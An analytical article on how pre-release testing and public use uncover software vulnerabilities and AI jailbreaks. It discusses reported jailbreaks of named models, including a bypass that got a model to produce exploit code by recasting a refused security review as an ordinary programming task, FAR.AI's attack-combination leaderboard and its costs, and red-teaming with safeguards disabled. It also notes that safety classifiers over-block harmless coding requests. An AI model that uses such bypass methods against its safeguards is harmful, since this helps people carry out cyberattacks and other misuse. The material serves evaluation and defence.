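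Early testers who can see the code have an advantage over later testers who can't, but it may not last. Anderson gives the example of dozens of insiders who test a product for months, followed by tens of thousands of outsiders who test a trial version. Even if the insiders are 100 times as efficient, he expects the outsiders' much larger total effort to outweigh theirs.

The equivalence holds only if the bugs are numerous, independent and similarly distributed, and if people find them at random and fix them immediately. Anderson wanted to draw attention to cases where these conditions fail. Hostile testers, for instance, often do much better than evaluators paid by the vendor. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption.

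The number of users may also be a poor measure of how much useful testing a product gets. Anderson estimates that Windows had 10 to 20 times as many users as GNU/Linux. If every user contributed equally to testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable, but both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Linux may have started with better code, or its users may have been better at finding and reporting faults.

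### What happened to released software

These models predict that people will go on finding faults for a long time, at a slowly falling rate. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, was more pessimistic. He could not rule out, from the vulnerability data he examined, that the rate of discovery stayed constant over long periods. If it did, finding and fixing vulnerabilities would have made little difference to the quality of the software.

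Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security a high priority. They collected the vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, and searched old source code by hand to find when each one had entered the system. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. The developers had audited the system's security extensively before that version and repaired many vulnerabilities without reporting them, so the audit had missed these 87.

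Developers fixed 55 of the 87 old vulnerabilities during the first seven versions and the other 32 during the last eight. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports was falling, but it fell slowly. The median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years.

A falling rate may mean that fewer vulnerabilities remain, or only that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter could not tell how many people had searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. Counts of fixes have a similar weakness. Neuhaus and Plattner's *Software Security Economics* (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and 21 for Apache Tomcat, a web server, and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. It is hard to tell from this whether more people produced more fixes or more vulnerabilities brought in more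 people.

Longer records also show a decline. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both products became less vulnerable over time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* plots how long 2,860 known vulnerabilities lasted in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The number still unfixed fell fairly steeply for about 1,000 days and then slowly, and some lasted more than 16 years. The plot includes only vulnerabilities that people eventually found, so it can't show how many remain.

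Users report ordinary bugs fastest when a product is new, but the first vulnerability often takes longer to be reported than the second. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages and compared the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. The first interval was longer in 431 releases (62%), a pattern they call the honeymoon effect. The median wait for the first vulnerability was 110 days, and individual waits ranged from one day to over three years.

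If people found vulnerabilities at a constant rate, the first interval would be longer about half the time. If they found the easy ones first and then slowed down, it would be longer less than half the time. The observed 62% is not far above 50%, and the 700 releases aren't independent cases because many are versions of the same products. Still, the effect appears in operating systems, servers and desktop programs, and in both open-source and closed-source software. The study counts only public reports, though, and an attacker may have been using a vulnerability before it was reported.

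Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet period mainly to unfamiliarity. Attackers have to learn how a new product works before they can break it, and each discovery makes the next one easier. The quiet period is shorter when a release reuses old code, because attackers already know it. The Register (2006) reported on earlier research that fitted an S-shaped curve to monthly vulnerability data and gave a second reason for a slow start, that a new product has few users.

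Anderson describes an extreme case. Banks had used special cryptographic processors to protect cash-machine PINs for some 20 years without any known attacks, mainly because few people outside the payment industry had paid the processors any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

### When AI systems do the searching

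Paddy, the lone attacker in Anderson's example, could search for only 1,000 hours a year because he had a day job. A lone attacker with a capable AI system isn't limited to his own hours and can now buy much of the time Paddy lacked. GPT-6 Astra's browser attack used up to 64 copies for 29 hours, which is at most 1,856 hours of model time, less than Paddy could search in two years. However, experts ran that trial, and an hour of a model's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's.

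If attackers and defenders both use AI tools to find faults, the equivalence result implies that neither side should gain an advantage. Suppose the tools let everyone search ten times faster. A company that uses them before release does ten times as much effective testing, which makes the remaining faults ten times harder to find. Attackers with the same tools then find those faults at the old rate, and more of the discovery happens before release.

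This doesn't work for software that people already use, because its developers tested it without the new tools. Whoever first runs the tools on that software will find vulnerabilities ten times as fast as before. The slow decline in OpenBSD and Linux suggests that old code still has many undiscovered vulnerabilities. Astra's attack came before the model's own release, but it was on a browser that people were already using, so for the browser's developers it was discovery after release.

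Faults can also remain long after they are found. Anderson cites Adams's finding that IBM fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time customers reported it. Customers also delay installing patches, because a patch may stop a critical system from working. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used published vulnerabilities for which patches existed. If AI tools produce ten times as many bug reports and developers can't fix bugs any faster, defenders will lose much of their advantage while the reports wait to be handled. Anderson anticipated this problem in the story of Brian, who sends Microsoft so many reports that the company starts ignoring him.

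AI search therefore seems likely to find faults in new software earlier, but to help attackers with old software when they search it first or developers are slow to repair it. If a company gives defenders its best tools first, they get some time to catch up, but that time is only useful if they can also write, test and install the patches.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The k/t rule requires that each failure come from a fault the developer can remove. A programmer can usually find the lines of code that caused a crash, change them and run the same test again. A language model has no such lines to change, and its failures depend on chance and on the exact wording of a request. If the developer trains the model to refuse one wording that caused a failure, other wordings may still cause it.

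Software repairs aren't perfect either. Cobb and Mills say Adams traced most of the failures he studied to attempts to fix earlier ones, while Clark and colleagues consider faults introduced by repairs a minority. Brady and colleagues mention a version of their model in which each repair removes 0.85 of a fault on average, and the failure rate still falls as 1/t. But if a repair to an AI model removes only a tenth of the weakness on average, the failure rate after t tests is k/(0.1t), ten times higher than with perfect repairs. The developer would need ten times as much testing to reach the same reliability. If the repairs only move the weakness to another wording, more testing may bring no improvement.

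Developers of AI models have some advantages. A classifier can block a whole family of harmful answers at once, much as a better compiler can remove a family of memory errors. Users of a hosted model also don't have to install patches, so when OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, everyone who used it got the fix. An open-weight model is closer to ordinary software in this respect, or worse, because people can keep the old version forever.

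New AI models don't seem to get the quiet period that new software often does, at least from jailbreakers. Several groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, whereas the median wait in the software study was 110 days. The two aren't quite comparable, because Clark and colleagues counted only vulnerabilities with a demonstrated practical exploit, and a claimed jailbreak may amount to much less. But their explanation for the quiet period also explains why a model might not have one. People attack a chatbot in ordinary language, using tricks they learned on earlier models, so much of a new model is familiar to them on the first day. A new version of ChatGPT also reaches hundreds of millions of existing users, while a new program may have to attract its users gradually.

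Familiarity with a model may matter more for abilities that nobody has elicited, because building the software around the model to bring them out could take months. If so, users could find many jailbreaks in the first weeks after release and still learn little about what experts can get the model to do.

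## How soon are released models jailbroken, and how serious are the jailbreaks?

People often claim to have jailbroken a new model within a few days of its release. The claims come from hobbyists, security firms and, in one case, Amazon. The jailbreaks have produced anything from directions for making a petrol bomb to answers to most of the harmful requests in an entire field, so knowing how quickly a model was jailbroken is of little use without knowing what the jailbreak produced.

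### The public record

SC Media covered the early claims about GPT-5. Three main accounts cover Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026: SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026), a post from 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, announced its results for four models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). A few days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

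| Model | Time since release | Who claimed it | What it unlocked | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Within a day | NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX | Instructions for explosive devices, such as petrol bombs | None reported; OpenAI gave a general statement about safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | First day | 0DIN | Not stated; 11 known jailbreaks still worked | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | Within 48 hours | Pliny the Liberator, a hobbyist | Information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation | Anthropic disputed it |
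| Claude Fable 5 | About two days | Amazon researchers | Several software vulnerabilities and code demonstrating how to exploit one | Anthropic confirmed it but called it minor |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not stated; published 29 July 2026 | FAR.AI | Most harmful requests in at least one high-risk field | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated; before 3 August 2026 | Not named | Help with cyberattacks | None reported |

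The GPT-5 jailbreaks took little effort. NeuralTrust got instructions for making petrol bombs in three messages, and Tenable in four. These cases show that GPT-5's refusals could fail, but they show very little about whether the model could help anyone do something new, because petrol bombs are simple and instructions for them are easy to find elsewhere. SPLX's results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business can add to a model. Across more than 1,000 attack scenarios, GPT-5 received a security score of 2.4% with no safety-related system prompt and 43.4% with a basic one.

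0DIN runs every new model through its catalogue of known jailbreaks. Hall reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the Fable 5 test ended early because Anthropic suspended access. The improvement is large, but developers can train models against jailbreaks that are already known. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or what the 11 jailbreaks produced, so readers can't calculate success rates or compare how serious the jailbreaks were. 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing.

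FAR.AI's results are more informative because they include the number of attempts. Its testers started with more than 60 publicly documented techniques and built tools to combine them. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity. The testers found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

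Random attacks produced 63 of the universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 of those on Gemini, succeeding in 6.3% and 1.8% of attempts. Expert-guided attacks produced the other 385 and 231, succeeding in 77% and 46% of attempts. An expert-guided attempt was about 12 times as likely to succeed on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini, even though the experts were combining public material. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the components of some of these attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

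For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate of attacks assembled at random from the same list, but no limit for techniques outside the list. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict the results, since FAR.AI described its attacks as a basic set and its standard as a minimum, but it means the leaderboard did not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was free of universal jailbreaks.

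Newer models seem to follow the same pattern. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and other models by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test lasting a few hours might not reveal.

### Why the record is hard to interpret

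Most of these claims come from hobbyists and firms that want publicity. People who try to jailbreak a model and fail seldom publish the result, so none of the claims except FAR.AI's include a count of failed attempts. A model that 10,000 people failed to jailbreak before one succeeded can therefore look the same as a model that was jailbroken on the first try.

The time to the first jailbreak also depends on how many people are trying. If each attacker has the same small chance of success in any hour and would need 1,000 hours on average, then 1,000 attackers who start at release will get their first success after about an hour. A popular model may therefore be jailbroken sooner than an obscure one with weaker safeguards. A reported time such as "within a day" also leaves out any preparation before release. Tenable's attack on GPT-5 resembled a technique that, according to Business Standard,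 Microsoft researchers described in 2024.

Other gaps in the record make models look safer than they are. Criminals keep their jailbreaks secret, and some researchers can't publish theirs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounties for biological and chemical jailbreaks to sign confidentiality agreements covering everything they find.

A lack of confirmation is weak evidence against a jailbreak claim. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in October 2025, with screenshots of the model's answers, and received only an automated reply. On 24 July 2026, someone claimed another universal jailbreak but withheld the method, and nobody appears to have publicly confirmed or refuted it. Withholding the method is responsible if it works, but outsiders then can't check the claim.

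The largest difficulty is that people mean different things by "jailbroken". Some call a model jailbroken if it says anything it would normally refuse to say, while FAR.AI requires success on three quarters of the requests in a field. There was a direct dispute about this over Fable 5, with more evidence than usual on both sides.

### Fable 5 and the hobbyist

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that check for risky requests. When they flag one, the system passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8.

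Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before launch. Anthropic had also reported over 1,000 hours of external bounty testing. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The company said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible for every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

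Pliny the Liberator, well known for jailbreaking AI models, announced a bypass within 48 hours of Fable 5's launch. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny said the method used several AI agents, and published screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects along with the model's supposed system prompt.

Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. The strongest protections, it said, are classifiers that run separately and keep working when the model's own refusals fail. The company added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available in public sources. It reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous material past the safeguards.

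For Anthropic, then, a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. A broader definition counts getting past any safeguard, including refusal training. Anthropic itself used a broader definition three weeks later in *Redeploying Fable 5*, which describes jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It includes a category for minor jailbreaks and places every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to then in it.

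The narrow definition is closer to what the public should worry about, because a model that repeats an encyclopaedia article on explosives hasn't made anybody more dangerous. But applying it means judging how useful an answer would be to an attacker, and developers usually judge their own products. Outsiders couldn't easily check Anthropic's verdict on Pliny, because only Anthropic has the full records and a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote an answer, especially when the system passes some requests to another model.

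### Amazon's report and the government's order

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, reported the jailbreak that led to the suspension. Hall attributes the shutdown to Pliny's post, but Anthropic and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* both trace it to Amazon's report. According to Axios, Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, two days after the launch, and said its researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

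Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. A letter imposing export controls arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

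The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, has given the most detailed public description of what Amazon did. Willison (2026), a software developer, collected her comments on his blog. According to him, Anthropic showed her the report, and she says Anthropic isn't paying her. By her account, Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when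 they presented the work as an ordinary programming task. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which she says took several manual steps.

Amazon hasn't published its report, and the government has given little public explanation. Anthropic says the letter didn't specify the security concern, and until 12 June the company had received only verbal evidence. The government's reasons are known mainly from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. One official said other models weren't a comparable threat because they didn't reach the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. A source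 close to Anthropic said the government knew about the planned release and didn't object.

### Did the testers miss something important?

Amazon found a way past the safeguards within about two days of release, after testers had spent thousands of hours on them. On the face of it, this is strong evidence that pre-release testing can miss things that people find very quickly. It's also awkward for Anthropic that the bypass was an ordinary request for programming help, which a tester might be expected to try on the first day, rather than a technique that takes months of specialist work and is easy to miss.

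Anthropic says the bypass gave access to nothing dangerous. It tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. An attacker could have got this help from many other models without a jailbreak. Moussouris also thought the government's response was out of proportion to the report, and said that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work.

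This is good evidence about what Amazon obtained if the comparison was fair. Anthropic doesn't say how many tries each model needed or how much code it had to search, and finding a flaw is much easier for a model that is told which file to check. The known vulnerabilities may also have appeared in the models' training data. But the exploit demonstration is hard to dispute, because an exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write can't require abilities that only Mythos has.

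Anthropic's other argument is that Fable 5 blocks many harmless requests on purpose. In a later post, Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, give attackers far more than they give defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into systems and developing exploits, are also part of the normal work of security professionals.
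- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and repairing known flaws.

The classifiers are meant to block all requests in the prohibited and high-risk groups. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, because a classifier that targets only clearly dangerous requests will miss some of them. Anthropic calls these additional blocked requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It argues that Amazon's bypass worked only on requests within this margin. Testers who found similar gaps before the launch could reasonably have ignored them while looking for something worse.

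That description fits most of what Amazon found, but it doesn't quite fit the exploit. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use that it intends to block, and separately says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Moussouris describes scripts that test whether a repair works. The same script can be both an exploit and a test, because showing that a flaw is gone requires trying to trigger it. The classifiers have to distinguish such code by its purpose, and in this case changing the wording of the request was enough to change the outcome.

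The government had a reasonable concern even if Amazon's output was harmless. Anthropic says Mythos, the model behind Fable 5's safeguards, was the most capable in the world at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a bypass of Fable 5 might be an early sign that someone could reach the rest of Mythos's abilities. Officials were right to be alarmed if the protections for harmless and dangerous requests were so similar that the same technique would have worked for ransomware. Nobody has published evidence that it would have, and Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities specific to Mythos.

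The case is also only limited evidence that large numbers of users find problems that testers miss. Amazon was a partner in Project Glasswing, and its security researchers ran the same tests on Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. Ordinary users had no access to Mythos. A few well-equipped specialists looked somewhere that earlier testers had missed or dismissed, and more specialists testing before the launch might have done so too.

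Amazon's finding didn't contradict the main claim from Anthropic's pre-release testing, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But when Anthropic repeated the claim on 30 June, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days, and the model had been offline since. Four weeks after the model returned, FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attempts, which supports the claim more than those three days of public use do.

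### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. However, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about excessive blocking before the suspension.

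The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't cover adaptive attacks. Repeating the technique unchanged could also work. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring may detect someone who keeps trying.

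The new classifier made Anthropic's product worse for programmers to block something that, by the company's own account, many other models do freely. That is a serious drawback if the bypass was as harmless as Anthropic says. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor at most, and adds that the company was also trying to write the rules for the whole industry.

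### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026 it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, written with feedback from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

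The level depends on scores for four qualities:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The highest score is for output that matches the work of an expert or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
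- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero.

Capability gain concerns what the model's answer contributes to a cyberattack, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models someone needs to get that answer. A method that only a skilled jailbreaker can use may still produce something that an expert hacker could not have written alone.

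The four scores add up to a provisional level, but if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Assessors can raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

Capability gain is relative to existing tools, so the level of a jailbreak can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that does so today scores zero, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability.

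In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of a similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each quality from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how low or high the final rating can go. The Forum asked for comments on the framework until 21 December and advised people not to rely on it in the meantime.

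The last column below is one possible scoring of Amazon's bypass, based on the public accounts by Anthropic and Moussouris.

| Quality | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing models or tools can already do as much | The model does about as well as it would without safeguards | 0 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign | 1 |
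| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to guide the model | A novice can carry out an automated attack with little effort | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 3 |

The bypass scores above zero for scope because it worked on several pieces of code, though it produced only one general kind of help. Deployment gets a low score because the researchers had to do several steps by hand. Discovery gets the maximum because the press has described the technique and a programmer could easily have stumbled on it anyway. These scores matter little, however, because the capability gain is zero. Scoring on Anthropic's scale therefore stops at CJS-0, and under the Forum's framework companies handle such a jailbreak through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

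If a government analyst rejected Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and gave the bypass 1 for capability gain, the total would be 6 out of 12. Half of those points would come from how easy the technique was to find. Giving capability gain so much weight therefore makes sense, because otherwise a harmless trick that everyone knows could outscore a dangerous one that few people can use. But the score then depends heavily on a single measurement, which in this case came from the company whose model was under suspicion.

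Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's framework but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, because developers have an incentive to understate the severity. They want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A shared scale would at least have shown Anthropic and the government where they disagreed. Anthropic was judging what Amazon had obtained, while the official who spoke to Axios seemed more concerned with what the model could do if the safeguards failed completely. Both frameworks grade only what a jailbreak obtained. A jailbreak that gives no capability gain can still be evidence that a safeguard is weaker than its developer believed.

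The moving baseline is also a problem when some models are much easier to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at a cost of about $58. If an attacker can cheaply get some kind of help from Grok, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 adds little. A low score describes that jailbreak fairly, but it means one company's poor safeguards can lower the official severity of jailbreaks in other companies' models. As released models become more capable, the ratings could stay low even as the help available to attackers improves.

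## Can expert testers with privileged access make up for smaller numbers?

Pre-release testers put in far fewer hours than users do, but they may find much more per hour. Developers can choose people with rare skills and show them how the safeguards work, which they would not show the public. If this made testers a thousand times as productive as ordinary users, 5,000 hours of testing would be equivalent to five million hours of public use.

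### What testers get that outsiders don't

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes what AISI received when it attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it several things that no ordinary attacker has:

- Prototype safeguards, which AISI could attack before OpenAI put them into the product.
- Versions of the models with some refusals removed, so that testers could study the other safeguards without first having to get past the refusals.
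- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, which sets out what the safeguards should block.
- The written reasoning of the safety monitors, the models that check conversations for misuse. Testers could use it to see why an attack had failed and what to change.
- The ability to have individual defences switched off. OpenAI also disabled account bans, so testers could keep going after the system caught them.

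Testers who can switch off defences one at a time can need far fewer attempts to find a successful attack. Suppose a product has three safeguards, and each independently lets through one attack in 100. An outsider who can see only whether the whole attack worked will need about a million attempts on average. A tester who can attack each safeguard separately will need about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total, plus the work of combining the three methods. Real safeguards aren't independent, and methods that work separately may not work together, so the actual reduction could be much smaller.

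The teams met about once a week from May to August 2025. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The attacks produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product or how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. Some of the weaknesses were configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

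Because testers have these advantages, it is more reassuring when they fail to find a jailbreak than when an outsider does. Their successes are also less alarming, since an outsider might never find the same attack. By the end of the work on GPT-5, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system, and it set off many moderation flags while developing them. OpenAI concludes that monitoring would probably flag a real attacker who tried this and eventually lead to a ban. This assumes the attacker develops the techniques on OpenAI's service, using accounts that OpenAI can link.

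Skill can matter as much as access. CAISI at first thought the two vulnerabilities it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers because of other protections. Its testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. Even a large number of casual users would be very unlikely to put such an attack together. But OpenAI's own testers hadn't found it either, and CAISI was still testing the product after its release.

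### How long AISI needs to break a model

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's red teaming, compared two models released six months apart. Davies's team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. That is a large improvement, but the 10 minutes involved very little searching because the team used a public attack it already knew. Davies calls time a rough measure.

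How long a jailbreak takes also depends on what the testers ask for. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in classifiers and training for particular dangers, and little of it to models becoming generally more capable. A model can therefore be well protected against biological misuse and still produce something offensive for a hobbyist on the day it is released.

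AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried. The UK government, summarising two years of AISI's tests, says that safeguards are improving but every system remains vulnerable to some form of bypass. Davies says the testers developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improved, so the safeguards might have become much harder for everyone else to break even if the time AISI took to jailbreak a model stayed the same from one year to the next.

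AISI's testers later developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including those where the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

According to the security vendor Penligent's account of the GPT-5.6 system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks supported long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's performance on public hacking tests intact. This made them much more serious than a trick that produces a single forbidden answer. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and put mitigations in place, but AISI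 expected further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

Testers found new jailbreaks in every round, which by the Good-Turing reasoning suggests that many remained. Expert testing found serious weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before the public could, but it didn't find them all.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak without special access

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures a much weaker attacker, one who combines known techniques and has no privileged access. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 components, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of the requests were technical and had each been reviewed by two experts, and the rest were more general but plainly harmful.

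Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have cost too much. The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per field and kept it for a given model and field if it succeeded on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again requiring success on half, and then on all 72 requests in that field. An attack had to succeed on at least three quarters of the 72 to count as a universal jailbreak.

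With random combinations, the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues' stricter estimate, which includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and adjusts for near-duplicates, was $102–$206 for Grok and $307–$581 for Gemini, depending on the field. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

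The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one by this method would cost at least $14,200 if one exists. They used the rule of three to estimate the highest rate of working attacks that the failed attempts still allow, then calculated the cost of finding one at that rate. This estimate is better read as a measure of how much FAR.AI searched than as the price of breaking either model. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many attacks on the same models and still found nothing, the figure would have been about ten times higher. The figure is also $14,200 for biological threats on Grok and Gemini, where the researchers found no universal jailbreak either.

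The automated graders may have missed some jailbreaks. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the misses in biology were spread evenly, an attack that succeeded on every request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been spread quite so evenly, because the expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biological jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of biological jailbreaks for all four main models is weaker evidence than it looks.

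The leaderboard also gives a rough idea of how much expertise helps. The expert-guided attacks, which were 12 to 26 times as likely to succeed as random ones, all came from one experienced red-teamer. If an expert hour is equivalent to 12 to 26 ordinary hours, the 5,000 hours of red teaming for GPT-5 would equal 60,000 to 130,000 ordinary hours. Users spending a combined 1,200 hours a week looking for faults, as in the earlier example, would then need one to two years to match that, instead of four weeks.

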